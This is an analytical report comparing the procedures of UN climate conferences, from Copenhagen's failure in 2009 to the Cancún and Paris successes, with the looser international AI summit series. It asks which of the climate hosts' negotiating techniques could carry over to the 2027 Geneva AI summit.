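# From Copenhagen to Paris: which climate summit techniques could work at AI summits

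## What are climate summits and AI summits, and how do their rules differ?

A climate summit is the yearly conference where almost every government negotiates on climate change under a United Nations treaty. The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 did not adopt an agreement, but the Paris conference of December 2015 adopted one with near-universal support. AI summits are newer and less formal meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027.

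People who think about the future of AI summits already draw on the climate talks. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) uses the way climate conferences choose their hosts as one model for the AI series. It is harder to say whether the methods that produced agreement in Paris in 2015 could work at an AI summit in Geneva. That depends a good deal on the rules of the two kinds of meeting, which have little in common.

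### The climate convention and its yearly conference

The parent treaty is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. Its initials, UNFCCC, also refer to the secretariat in Bonn that serves it. Governments adopted the convention in May 1992, and it took effect in March 1994. It has 198 parties (197 states and the European Union), according to the UNFCCC's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. Its aim is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate. In January 2026 the United States became the first country to announce that it would withdraw, according to the explainer *What Is the UNFCCC*.

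Rich countries have greater obligations under the convention than poor ones. An annex lists the industrialised countries, which were to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000 and help pay for climate action elsewhere. The list reflects the world of 1992. According to *Conference Diplomacy*, a Norwegian negotiator's account (Brun, 2016), industrialised countries produced more than half of global emissions in the 1990s, but the share of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had since fallen to a third. Governments were nonetheless unable to revise the list.

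The parties meet once a year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP. Copenhagen was the 15th session (COP15) and Paris the 21st (COP21). A COP lasts about two weeks and is very large. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–15 December 2007* (2007) puts attendance at the 2007 Bali session at over 10,800 people, including about 3,500 government officials. Only the plenary, the meeting of all parties, can adopt a decision, but most bargaining happens in working groups open to every party and in smaller closed meetings. Whatever a COP fails to settle goes automatically onto the next year's agenda, so a bad conference does not end the process.

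The host government normally supplies the COP's president, and its team is called the presidency. Under the draft rules in the UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), the office normally rotates among five regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe with a few others such as the United States and Australia. The president opens and closes meetings, decides who speaks and rules on points of order. The rules give the president "complete control of the proceedings", but he or she remains under the authority of the conference and may not speak for his or her own country, so another delegate has to do that.

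Formally, the presidency controls only procedure, but two of its procedural powers give it more influence than they seem to. The UNFCCC's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017) allows a president to invite a few parties to a closed meeting of "friends of the chair", where no formal rules apply, and to put forward his or her own draft, an exception to the principle that only parties make proposals. The president is supported by the Bureau, an elected steering committee of eleven, and by the permanent secretariat, which drafts the agenda, services the meetings and keeps the documents, so a new host inherits a staff and a calendar.

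Countries rarely negotiate alone. The five regional groups exist mainly for elections, so governments pursue their interests through political blocs. The UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* lists sixteen. The largest is the Group of 77 and China, formed in 1964, with about 135 developing countries. Its chair often speaks for all of them, though their interests diverge, since they include both oil exporters and islands threatened by rising seas. Thirty-nine small island and low-lying coastal states press for deep emission cuts through the Alliance of Small Island States. Brazil, South Africa, India and China formed BASIC in 2009, the year of Copenhagen, to coordinate the positions of the big emerging economies. According to *Die Verhandlungsgruppen in Paris* (2015), a Swiss government briefing on the blocs, the European Union speaks with one voice. The United States, Japan, Canada and several other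 rich countries belong to the looser Umbrella Group. A country can belong to several blocs at once, but with few exceptions the blocs follow the division in the treaty's annex between rich countries and the rest.

### Decisions without votes

The COP takes nearly all its decisions by consensus, which means a decision passes without a vote if no party formally objects. A government can let a text pass while stating on record that it rejects parts of it. The UNFCCC guide describes this practice, drawing on a memorandum by the UN's chief lawyer.

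Climate talks run on consensus because the parties never agreed on a voting rule. UN conferences usually try for consensus and vote if that fails, and the draft rules for the climate talks allowed for a two-thirds majority vote as a fallback. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, describes how Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters fought this rule before the first COP in 1995, with advice from US-based lobbyists who had ties to the fossil fuel and car industries. The oil exporters wanted to keep the power to block a strong treaty. Rich countries added to the deadlock by insisting on consensus for decisions about money, where developing countries could have outvoted them. Each COP still applies the rules in draft, except the one on voting. A three-quarters majority can amend the treaties, but parties are reluctant to vote even on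 small procedural matters.

It is also unclear how many countries must object to stop a decision. Six countries opposed the Copenhagen text, and the conference did not adopt it. A year later, at COP16 in Cancún, the president overruled Bolivia, the only country to object, and in Paris in 2015 the president declared the agreement adopted without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak. Depledge describes two cases in which groups of three countries got different results. In Doha in 2012 the president ignored Russia, although Belarus and Ukraine supported it, while in 2018 Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States blocked a text that welcomed a scientific report. Much seems to depend on which countries object and how willing the president is to overrule them.

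### The Kyoto Protocol and the 2012 deadline

The convention put no binding limit on anyone's emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, a later treaty that the parties adopted in December 1997, set binding limits for industrialised countries only. According to the UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*, 37 industrialised and ex-communist countries and the European Union accepted individual targets, which added up to an average cut of 5 per cent from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, took on no targets, on the reasoning that the countries responsible for most of the greenhouse gas already in the air should act first.

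The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and emissions grew fastest in countries it did not bind. Its targets also expired at the end of 2012, and without a successor no country would have had a binding limit from 2013 on. The protocol had taken more than seven years to enter into force after its adoption, so governments could not wait until 2012 to negotiate a successor.

In Bali in December 2007, governments agreed to finish negotiations in Copenhagen two years later and split the work into two tracks. On the protocol track, negotiators were to set new targets for the industrialised countries that had joined Kyoto. The convention track included all parties, among them the United States and the large developing countries, and covered a long-term goal, emission cuts, adaptation to a warmer climate, technology and finance. The UNFCCC's later *Bali Road Map Intro* says the timetable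 "may have been overly optimistic". Governments eventually agreed on a second round of Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020, but the amendment that set them only took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

### The AI summits

No comparable history preceded the AI summits. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first meeting to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, counted 28 governments, including China's, that backed its joint outcome. About 118 countries took part in the fourth summit, in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic also attended. The Geneva summit is planned as a two-day meeting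 on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

| Date | Host | Who attended | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | 28 governments, including China; company heads; civil society groups | Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | Governments and leading AI companies | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments by companies |
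| February 2025 | France (Paris) | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI |
| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | About 118 countries; company heads | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Expected: governments, international organisations, companies, academics and civil society groups | None yet |

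### How the two sets of rules differ

A treaty requires COPs to meet, whereas AI summits depend on a government offering to host. In January 2026, the Swiss Federal Council, the country's cabinet, said in a press release, *AI Summit 2027* (2026), that Switzerland was willing to host the next one, with the final decision left to the New Delhi summit a month later. There the Swiss president announced Geneva as the next venue and named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Velasco and colleagues had complained a year earlier that this ad hoc way of finding hosts made planning hard. Notice has since increased to sixteen months for Geneva and about two years for the Emirates, but no rule guarantees a host after 2028.

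AI summits also have no fixed subject, because no treaty sets one. Bletchley dealt with the safety of the most advanced systems. Seoul added innovation and inclusion, and the Paris AI summit had five workstreams, including one on the future of work. Before the Paris meeting, Velasco warned in *The AI Summit Series* that this breadth would blur the series' identity and make it harder for each host to build on the previous host's work.

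The AI summit series also has no members. A party to the climate convention attends a COP by right, whereas an AI summit's host decides whom to invite. The series has no permanent secretariat, so Swiss ministries are preparing the Geneva meeting, with one of them in the lead. The Swiss government estimates that the main event will cost around 6 million francs. The Swiss worked closely with India on the handover out of goodwill, as no rule required it. Velasco and colleagues see some merit in the arrangement, since a host's head of government will support a summit that the host can shape to its own priorities. They still recommended a small core staff that would stay on from one summit to the next.

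The largest difference is that a COP decision is made by all the parties, while an AI summit's declaration belongs only to those who endorse it. The draft New Delhi declaration that the Council of the EU circulated ended with an empty list of "endorsing countries" and described the guidelines it was meant to promote as "voluntary and non-binding". The Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed by 21 February 2026. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had also joined. About 118 countries took part in the summit, so about a quarter seem to have stayed out, and the declaration went ahead anyway. At a COP, any one of them could have tried to stop it. The drawback of the AI summits' approach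 is that a government that dislikes a text can decline to sign instead of bargaining over it.

Companies can attend a COP only as observers. They cannot vote or make proposals, and they cannot attend the smaller closed meetings. Depledge recounts that in the 1990s lobbyists passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations so openly that the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the plenary floor. At Bletchley, by contrast, the heads of AI laboratories joined Sunak, the US vice-president and the president of the European Commission for the private closing session. Companies also sign their own documents at AI summits, as they did in Seoul. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes two voluntary pledges they made in New Delhi, the first of which was to produce evidence on how people use AI. Velasco argues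 that the Seoul commitments could not have come out of a forum of states such as the G7. That may be a little strong, since the G7 had drafted a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, but governments wrote that code, while the companies themselves signed the Seoul commitments.

### When a technique transfers

Because the rules differ so much, simply copying climate summit techniques at AI summits is a poor idea. For example, a president's skill in getting past a lone objector is worth little at a meeting where no objector can block anything. Other climate techniques may suit AI summits better, but each has to be checked against the rules of AI summits.

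The first test of a climate summit technique is whether it helped cause the 2015 Paris result. Much besides procedure changed between 2009 and 2015, so a technique's use in Paris is not enough reason to copy it. The second test is what conditions it needed. It may have relied on a deadline that every government accepted, years of preparatory meetings, or a secretariat that could draft overnight. The third is whether AI summits meet those conditions or a host could create them in time. For the Geneva summit, Switzerland would have to do so by June 2027, with a team drawn from its ministries and a guest list it writes itself.

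## What went wrong at Copenhagen in 2009?

French officials spent years studying Copenhagen before they hosted the 2015 Paris climate conference, according to *How France Delivered COP21* (Tørstad, 2026). The Danish hosts had prepared intensely for more than three years, according to *The Runaway Summit* (Meilstrup, 2010). *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) compares the Danish and French presidencies, using 31 interviews, mostly with negotiators, and insiders' published accounts. It finds that no earlier host had invested as much as Denmark, but concludes that the Danes lost the trust of the governments whose permission they needed.

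### Denmark's promises and its two teams

The presidency was due to go to Latin America, and Brazil would have taken it. Thomas Becker, Denmark's lead climate negotiator, suggested to the climate minister, Connie Hedegaard, that Denmark offer to host instead. He won over Brazil and other developing countries by promising that Denmark would run a process that did not favour rich countries, and that it would aim for a legally binding agreement with substantial money for poorer ones.

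Such promises matter more under a consensus rule than under majority voting. A president who needs two-thirds of the votes can succeed even if some governments are disappointed, but under consensus any government can block a decision, so the president needs the goodwill of them all. The president also needs the parties' cooperation to hold closed meetings or propose compromises.

At first the Danes did well on this count. Becker had unusually warm relations with negotiators from developing countries, and delegates respected Hedegaard. Her ministry held a series of informal meetings, the Greenland Dialogue, where 20 to 30 ministers from rich and poor countries could talk without having to agree on anything.

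Lars Løkke Rasmussen became prime minister in 2009. His chief adviser on the talks, Bo Lidegaard, had worked on the G20, where the leaders of a few large economies settle matters among themselves, and he thought the UN process was hopelessly inefficient. Lidegaard wanted to agree a deal with the United States and a few others first, and expected the rest to accept it. At the G8 summit in July, Rasmussen found that other leaders were also impatient with the UN process. In September the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, informally encouraged him to test a Danish compromise with individual governments. Hedegaard's team, meanwhile, stuck to the formal negotiations, in which the parties write the text themselves.

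Lidegaard had some reason to be impatient. By October the negotiators' draft was 200 pages long and had about 2,000 options in brackets, which marked wording that governments had not agreed on. A negotiating session that month barely reduced their number. The quarrel between the two Danish teams then reached a crisis, and Becker resigned on 16 October, seven weeks before the conference opened.

Becker had been the presidency's main contact with African governments and with ALBA, a bloc of left-wing Latin American states. Four of its members, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua, led the objections on the final night. Walker and Biedenkopf suggest that Becker might have talked them out of objecting. Nobody can know, but when a decision requires consensus, a good relationship with Nicaragua can matter as much at the end of the talks as one with the United States.

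Shortly after Becker left, Rasmussen announced that Copenhagen would aim for a "politically binding" agreement, which governments could turn into a legal one the following year. The US Congress was clearly not going to pass a climate law before December, so a legally binding treaty that included the United States had become unlikely. But the announcement broke Becker's promise to Brazil. The four BASIC countries, including Brazil, took offence and responded by "implacably sticking to the rules", according to one account that Walker and Biedenkopf cite. This retaliation was effective because the rules gave a president little power beyond running the meeting.

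The split also made the presidency easy to exploit. *The management of multilateral negotiations* (Monheim, 2015) quotes a Danish organiser as saying that speaking with two voices had "created room for countries to play games with us". The presidency's relations with the climate convention's secretariat were tense too, so the people who knew the process best could do little to help.

### The Danish text and its leak

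A week before the conference, the presidency invited between 20 and 30 countries to a secret meeting to discuss its draft of a compromise agreement. Hedegaard did not want to send the draft out beforehand, because she feared a leak, but the United States, China and Russia asked for copies and the Danes sent them. On the second day of the conference, *The Guardian* published a version, which became known as the "Danish text".

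*Bad COP and Not Much "Hopenhagen"* (Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone, 2023), a Harvard teaching case, reproduces much of the newspaper's report. The draft would have limited warming to 2°C and mentioned $10 billion a year in aid from 2012, but left most other figures blank for the leaders to fill in. Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who chaired the Group of 77 and China, complained that it tried "to treat rich and poor countries as equal". Yvo de Boer, who headed the secretariat, replied that it was an informal paper with no official standing. He was right, but this did little to calm delegates who had just learned that the host was drafting the outcome without them.

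Chairs commonly write compromises. Governments seldom propose concessions themselves, since doing so weakens their stated position, and a compilation of everyone's wording only gets longer. A chair can break the deadlock with a chair's text, a single draft that proposes the compromises. Under a consensus rule, however, this works only if the parties are willing to accept a text from that chair. The leak ended that willingness in the first week, before the Danes had formally proposed anything.

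Brazil, China, India and Sudan insisted that a host could introduce a text only if the parties asked for one. China had requested an advance copy of the Danish text, so it cannot have objected only to the secrecy. A Danish official recalled a bilateral meeting at which the Chinese representative called a Danish proposal "so bad and unbalanced that we didn't even photocopy it". Other groups began writing rival drafts. The BASIC draft would have required rich countries to cut emissions by 40 per cent by 2020 and left action by developing countries voluntary.

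### A week of deadlock

The organisers accredited more than 40,000 people for a venue that held 15,000. Delegates queued for hours in sub-zero temperatures, and China's environment minister could not get in for two days. As the leaders' arrival approached, the presidency cut observer passes to 1,000 and then to 90. The queues probably did not decide the outcome by themselves, and a host that needed only a simple majority could have ignored them. But the Danes needed every government's cooperation, and many delegations already suspected that the host meant to keep them out of the real negotiations.

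The working groups made no progress. Governments repeated their positions and spent much of their time arguing over which texts the conference could discuss. After six days the African countries and the least developed countries asked to suspend talks on everything except further emission cuts by rich countries. A negotiator from a rich country complained that "all they do is block any progress for procedural reasons". The draft was meant to shrink in the first week but had grown, and it still contained thousands of brackets when the heads of government began to arrive.

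More than 115 leaders came. De Boer later called it a serious mistake to invite them all, according to the blog Global Warming Is Real. The organisers had expected the leaders to settle a few remaining points and sign, but nothing was ready to sign. The leaders also needed looking after, which occupied people who might have finished the work. A small country's whole delegation could be busy with its head of state.

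### A new president and a refused mandate

When the leaders' part of the conference opened, Hedegaard stepped down and Rasmussen took over as president. The official reason was that a prime minister should preside over other heads of government, though some observers suspected that the two had fallen out over how to run the meeting. Rasmussen had been in office for less than a year and had no experience of UN negotiations. This might have mattered less under majority voting, but a COP president has to judge when opposition is weak enough to declare a consensus, and governments are more likely to accept that ruling from someone who knows the rules.

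The new presidency announced that it would propose two texts "based substantially" on those of the working groups. Delegates took the phrase to mean the Danish text under another name and rejected the proposal without seeing it. The presidency also asked for a mandate to form a closed "friends of the chair" group. Developing countries refused, saying the process lacked transparency, and no majority could overrule them.

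The presidency lost a full day to arguments over how to proceed. This pushed the closing plenary from Friday to Saturday, and many leaders had booked flights for Friday. Monheim raises the possibility that Barack Obama and other leaders could have persuaded the doubters to accept the text if they had been in the hall. Leaders can press one another in ways that tired officials cannot, though it is far from certain that Venezuela's government would have yielded to an American president.

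### Twenty-eight leaders, then five

The Danes had no usable draft, so they gathered 28 leaders (accounts vary between 26 and 30) in a room to write one line by line. They left out some 85 to 90 other heads of state and government and did not tell them where the room was. One delegate remembered seeing Hugo Chávez, the Venezuelan president, wandering the halls looking for the negotiations. Another chatted with a man from Tanzania for five minutes before realising he was the country's president.

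Almost every large negotiation relies on small groups, because nearly 200 governments cannot draft a paragraph together and tend to make concessions only in private. The Danish group was weak because the parties had not agreed to it. The presidency picked the members itself, shortly after governments had turned down its request for a similar meeting. Countries outside the room therefore had no reason to feel bound by the result, and any of them could object when it reached the plenary. One delegate heard people say they would reject whatever came out of the room.

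The group made slow progress. China had sent a diplomat instead of its leader, and he kept leaving to check whether a proposal was acceptable. Eventually the Chinese asked for a break to confer with Brazil, India and South Africa. Obama walked in on their meeting, "accidentally" by his own account, and would not leave until they had a deal. Negotiators told Monheim that the discussion there was more constructive than elsewhere at the conference. The five countries reached a compromise, but they left out the European Union, which had offered to cut its emissions by 20 per cent and to go further if others did the same.

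Obama announced the agreement to the press and flew home ahead of a snowstorm. Several delegations first heard of it from the news. Small states that had spent two years in the formal talks could now accept a deal made by five countries or try to stop it.

### The closing plenary

Rasmussen presented the text to the full conference at about three o'clock on Saturday morning and proposed an hour's break for delegates to read it. Many were seeing it for the first time. Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua had already submitted their own text, in which they asked the conference to suspend the talks and resume them some months later. According to Dannecker and colleagues, the rules required the conference to deal with the four countries' text first.

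Rasmussen ignored requests for a point of order, a complaint about procedure that a chair must hear at once. Claudia Salerno, Venezuela's lead negotiator, banged her country's nameplate on the desk until her hand bled, then asked whether a sovereign country had to draw blood to be heard. Rasmussen also called for a vote, although the parties had never adopted a voting rule. Monheim reports that he then admitted in front of the delegates that he did not know "your rules". A diplomatic cable published by Scoop's *Cablegate* relays a Danish newspaper's story that the prime minister, feeling humiliated, shouted at Lidegaard in front of the Danish delegates. The newspaper relied on one unnamed source, so the story may be exaggerated.

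Most governments wanted to adopt the text, including all the developed countries and the spokespeople for the small islands, the least developed countries and the African Group. Walker and Biedenkopf name five of the six objectors: Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Sudan. Sudan's delegate called the text "a suicide note for Africa", but most of the criticism was about how it had been produced.

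The six countries that objected would have lost any vote, but the summit decided by consensus. The president, Rasmussen, would have had to declare the text adopted over their protests and rely on the other delegations to support the ruling, as Mexico's foreign minister did a year later when Bolivia objected. Rasmussen had little authority left to do this, because he had just ignored points of order and tried to hold a vote.

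After nearly 12 hours, someone in a huddle with Ban Ki-moon suggested that the conference "take note" of the document, which meant recording that it existed without approving it. Delegates agreed, and the session ended on Saturday afternoon. Many had already gone home, and about 30 people were left when the conference finished its remaining business while workers took down the venue.

### What the Copenhagen Accord contained

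The document, the Copenhagen Accord, was three pages long and had no legal force. Its main points were these:

- **Temperature:** a goal of keeping global warming below 2°C.
- **Emissions:** developed countries would submit targets for 2020 by 31 January 2010, and developing countries would list the actions they planned to take. Each government chose its own figures.
- **Money:** developed countries set a goal of raising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change.

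Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, the Accord also covered action by developing countries. It had no way to check whether the pledges were enough in total, or to raise them if they were not. Because the conference had not adopted it, governments that supported it had to say so individually, and about 140 did within a year. Monheim writes that the parties formally adopted the compromise in Cancún in 2010, while Tørstad says this took two years. Some participants now see the Accord as a hidden success because it introduced self-chosen pledges.

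The leaked Danish text had also contained the 2°C limit and a sum for aid, though a smaller one for an earlier date. The two documents differed, but their overlap supports the view that delegates objected to how the Danes had produced their draft as well as to its contents.

### How much blame the Danes deserve

The most detailed evidence against the hosts comes from Monheim's 55 confidential interviews, of about an hour each, with senior negotiators from every coalition, UN officials, the lead organisers and observers. Walker and Biedenkopf report that, in his book, 95 per cent of respondents rated the Danish presidency's ability to manage the negotiations as low, and 97.5 per cent said the process lacked transparency and inclusiveness. His policy paper gives slightly different figures, with all the interviewees saying that the process was not transparent and 97 per cent saying that it excluded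 people.

Such lopsided figures are reason for some caution. Several of the interviews date from 2011, when everyone knew that Copenhagen had failed and that Cancún had gone better, and people tend to remember a failed meeting as a badly run one. Negotiators may also prefer to blame the host rather than their own government. Still, they distinguished between the two Danish teams. About half credited Hedegaard's team with a high level of expertise, while nearly all complained that Rasmussen's team had few contacts and little experience. Danish officials themselves admitted the rivalry between the teams, which is stronger evidence than an outsider's complaint.

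Tørstad's policy brief cites a systematic content analysis of government statements, so its evidence does not depend on anyone's memory. Negative judgements of Copenhagen's procedures outnumbered positive ones by nearly four to one. Tørstad does not name the study in the brief, but its method matches that of his doctoral thesis, *After reform* (Tørstad, 2021), for which he coded 9,546 statements by member states about the legitimacy of the climate talks, the world trade system and the UN Security Council. He coded judgements of procedure separately from judgements of results, so a complaint about a weak agreement would not count as a complaint about a secret meeting.

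But governments choose their public words for effect. A country that does not want to limit its emissions may find it easier to call the meeting undemocratic than to say so, and Monheim warns that dissatisfied delegates use procedure this way. The four-to-one ratio therefore shows how widely governments criticised the process, but not how many would have accepted the same text from a host they trusted.

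The Danes have a reasonable defence for writing their own text. Governments had spent two years on a draft that no minister could use, and they had not settled who should cut emissions or whether the result should be legally binding, so somebody had to write a compromise. One delegate said at the time that without one the leaders would in effect "need to start from scratch", which is more or less what happened. A member of the Danish presidency told Walker and Biedenkopf that the parties "probably would have accepted the text" if the Danes had been able to table it. That person had a stake in defending the proposal, but another interviewee, an experienced negotiator, also thought it was balanced and realistic. The negotiator said it came too late, though, because "nobody trusted the Danes anymore".

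Tørstad's brief calls the root cause of the failure "procedural, not substantive". That seems right about the final night. The United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the European Union had all accepted the Accord by then, so a clash between the major powers cannot explain why the conference did not adopt it. The brief's explanation is less convincing for the content of the Accord, which was short and non-binding mainly because the United States would not accept a binding treaty without the large developing countries, and they would not accept binding limits. A better conference president might have got the three-page Accord adopted, but probably could not have made it much stronger.

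## How did the hosts in Cancún and Paris win agreement?

In late 2010, governments at COP16 in Cancún, Mexico, passed the Cancún Agreements, which were very similar in content to the Copenhagen Accord they had refused to adopt a year earlier. Little had changed in that year except the way the hosts ran the talks, so Walker (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Global Negotiations*, treats Cancún as strong support for the view that fair treatment makes delegates more willing to agree.

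### Cancún, one year later

Mexico's first task was to rebuild trust in the UN process. Walker, drawing on Monheim's research, describes the Mexican hosts as inclusive, sensitive and respectful. Claudia Salerno, the Venezuelan delegate who had bloodied her hand in Copenhagen, was "easy to work with" in Cancún because she could give her opinions, according to a Danish official who heard this from colleagues close to the Mexican presidency. The same official thought the Danes could have defused some of the opposition by spending more time talking to her. This view is probably sincere, since it is awkward for a member of the Danish team to admit.

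Bolivia still objected to the final text. Patricia Espinosa, Mexico's foreign minister and the president of the conference, held that consensus did not mean unanimity. She noted the objection for the record and declared the decision adopted. The rules were the same as in Copenhagen the year before, but the Latin American governments that had sided with Bolivia there did not join it this time, and the other delegations backed the ruling. The drawback was that small governments now knew a veto might not count unless others used theirs too.

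Comparing Copenhagen with Cancún isolates the host's conduct better than any other comparison in the climate talks, but Mexico also had an easier job than Denmark. Many governments had already accepted the content by endorsing the Copenhagen Accord individually. Few people expected a full treaty from Cancún, and most governments probably dreaded a second collapse.

The French borrowed from Mexico and later hosts. Gonda (2016), a COP21 adviser in the French foreign ministry, interviewed the presidency's team for *Négocier pour la planète. Récits de la COP21*. One member told him that their method was Mexican in substance and South African in form. The team also got a warning from Peru, the 2014 host, never to show anyone a draft before it went online.

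### One team, many visits

In late 2013 the parties accepted France's offer to host. In September 2014 the French government put officials from its foreign and environment ministries into a single team under one roof, led by Laurence Tubiana, a veteran of the climate talks. The foreign ministry had the final say, and its minister, Laurent Fabius, became president of the conference. The environment ministry lost the leading role, but delegations could no longer play rival teams off against each other, as they had with the Danes. Fabius was new to climate policy, but he had been prime minister in the 1980s and knew the UN from France's seat on the Security Council.

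The team then spent more than a year visiting governments. Four "roaming ambassadors", chosen for their knowledge of particular regions rather than of climate change, went to more than 150 countries between them. Tubiana made an estimated 45 to 50 trips, and Fabius averaged one journey around the world a month. French embassies regularly asked host governments for their views. Each of the 20 to 30 people on the negotiating team specialised in a subject and a region. The team also held dinners for the various blocs, simply to get to know people.

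Through all this travel, the French learned what each government could accept and showed each one that they took it seriously. An experienced chair of climate talks told Walker that travelling to a country "is the proof of your respect". A negotiator from the least developed countries said that French engagement came across "not as an obligation, but a conviction".

The French effort was also very expensive. Walker and Biedenkopf conclude that it exceeded even Denmark's, the previous record, and their interviewees thought very few other countries had the diplomatic network to attempt it. Tørstad advises future hosts to plan the size of their teams well in advance, because a presidency without enough staff will struggle to carry out any of the other French techniques.

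### The partnership with Peru

Delegates from developing countries tend to assume that a rich host will favour other rich countries. France's membership of the European Union made this harder to overcome, so France kept a visible distance from the EU and worked closely with Peru, the outgoing president. The French foreign ministry's own review says that Peru helped the French understand how developing countries saw the talks. In return, France had to share the running of the preparatory meetings, which seems a small concession.

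At those meetings, France and Peru allowed ministers only short general remarks instead of the prepared statements they normally read out at such events. They then split the ministers into small groups to answer pointed questions they had not seen in advance. Nobody could quote what another participant said there. Brun, Norway's chief negotiator, thought this produced real dialogue, and that the meetings resembled the final bargaining in Paris closely enough to serve as preparation for it.

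The private ministerial meetings could easily have looked like another Greenland Dialogue, with another Danish text to follow. So Fabius and Tubiana kept saying that the meetings did not replace the formal negotiations, and they published a summary of each one online.

The formal negotiations were meanwhile going badly. In early October 2015 the co-chairs of the working group drafting the agreement issued a shortened text. Nozipho Mxakato-Diseko, the South African ambassador who chaired the Group of 77 and China, rejected it as extremely unbalanced. When the co-chairs asked her bloc to justify its additions, she compared the situation to apartheid. Governments put their proposals back in, and the number of brackets rose. With less than two months to go, developing countries were still willing to reject a chair's draft. France benefited from the episode because it had not written that draft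 and could see which omissions had caused offence.

### Leaders on the first day

To avoid a repeat of Copenhagen's last days, Ban Ki-moon and the French invited the leaders to Paris for the first day, 30 November, and asked each to speak for three minutes. According to the World Economic Forum's *How the world got a climate deal*, an account by two Reuters journalists, several leaders, including Vladimir Putin, had privately assured Ban beforehand that they would not block an agreement, which under a consensus rule helps almost as much as supporting it.

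France invited the leaders to the opening of the summit, so it could not have them press reluctant delegations in person on the last night. The leaders partly made up for this by phone. Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed the remaining obstacles after they had gone home.

The presidency also started early. A COP usually opens with an argument over how to divide the subjects among working groups. On Saturday 28 November, the French presented a plan of work to the lead negotiators, who agreed to their request to skip that argument. The opening plenary took place on Sunday evening, before the conference had officially begun, and the working groups met on Monday morning. This saved a full day, about as much time as the Danes had lost to disputes over procedure.

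The request was risky because a refusal would have shown on the first weekend that the presidency lacked support. Its success also depended on the earlier visits, since negotiators were giving up a chance to bargain over the agenda and were unlikely to do that for a host they suspected of rigging it.

### "No surprises" and the confessionals

Tubiana spent 2015 promising negotiators that there would be no surprises and that France was not preparing a text of its own. She told them "this is going to be your text". When Fabius's presidency took charge of the draft on 5 December, he repeated the promise to all the parties as a "no-surprise policy". He announced each next step at the Paris Committee, a plenary that met at seven in the evening and was open to journalists and campaigners. The organisers also streamed the open negotiations live online so that delegations too small to attend every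 meeting could follow them.

The French were often improvising in private, though outsiders mostly saw a clear plan. One of them told Gonda that the team was in crisis mode the whole time. The promise made improvisation harder, because Fabius had to take each step he announced and the team could not try out a draft on its allies first.

During the conference, any delegation could ask for a private meeting with the presidency at any hour. These meetings, known as "confessionals", were short, and the French mainly listened. A Dutch negotiator recalled that "it was not much of a conversation". Regional experts wrote down what each government could not accept and what it might concede, and the presidency used these notes to draft compromises. Fabius held around fifty bilateral meetings in the second week. The presidency also met each negotiating bloc before publishing a new draft, and the blocs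 often brought 20 or 30 people.

Confessionals work because a government has less reason to hide its real limits from a neutral chair than from its opponents. As the days passed, delegates spoke more plainly. Some gave confidential papers to the French, or revealed what their own bloc knew about other blocs. A few of Gonda's interviewees thought that most of their information came this way. They spoke of "pink lines", positions that a government defended in public as red lines but would give up. The French had to cross-check everything they were told, since a delegate could also give them a false limit.

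Fabius's public sessions were slower. He let everyone speak, sometimes until the early hours, and commented now and then to show that he was following. Delegates mostly repeated what everybody already knew. An observer of many climate conferences described the discussions as "long and painful", but noted that Fabius met little opposition when he drew his own conclusion afterwards. Walker explains this with psychology experiments, which have found that people accept a disappointing result more readily if someone has heard them out, even when nothing they said could have changed it.

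The delegates' comfort also mattered. France fed its guests well and moved them around efficiently. One interviewee contrasted this with Copenhagen, where ministers stood in the snow, and said that most developing countries see such comforts as a form of respect.

### Work for ministers and for old opponents

In the second week, Fabius asked about a dozen ministers to lead talks on the hardest questions. They usually worked in pairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, so that neither side could easily accuse the chairs of bias. Norway's environment minister, Tine Sundtoft, and Saint Lucia's sustainable development minister, James Fletcher, led the talks on long-term goals and the rules for raising pledges over time. The ministers met Fabius each afternoon and reported to the whole conference in the evening.

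According to Brun, who worked with the two ministers, some countries' stated positions insisted on exactly what others refused. To reach agreement, the ministers held late sessions for government delegates only. Delegations left by choice as the night went on, until only those who cared most about the point remained. This smaller group agreed on wording and then took it to everyone else.

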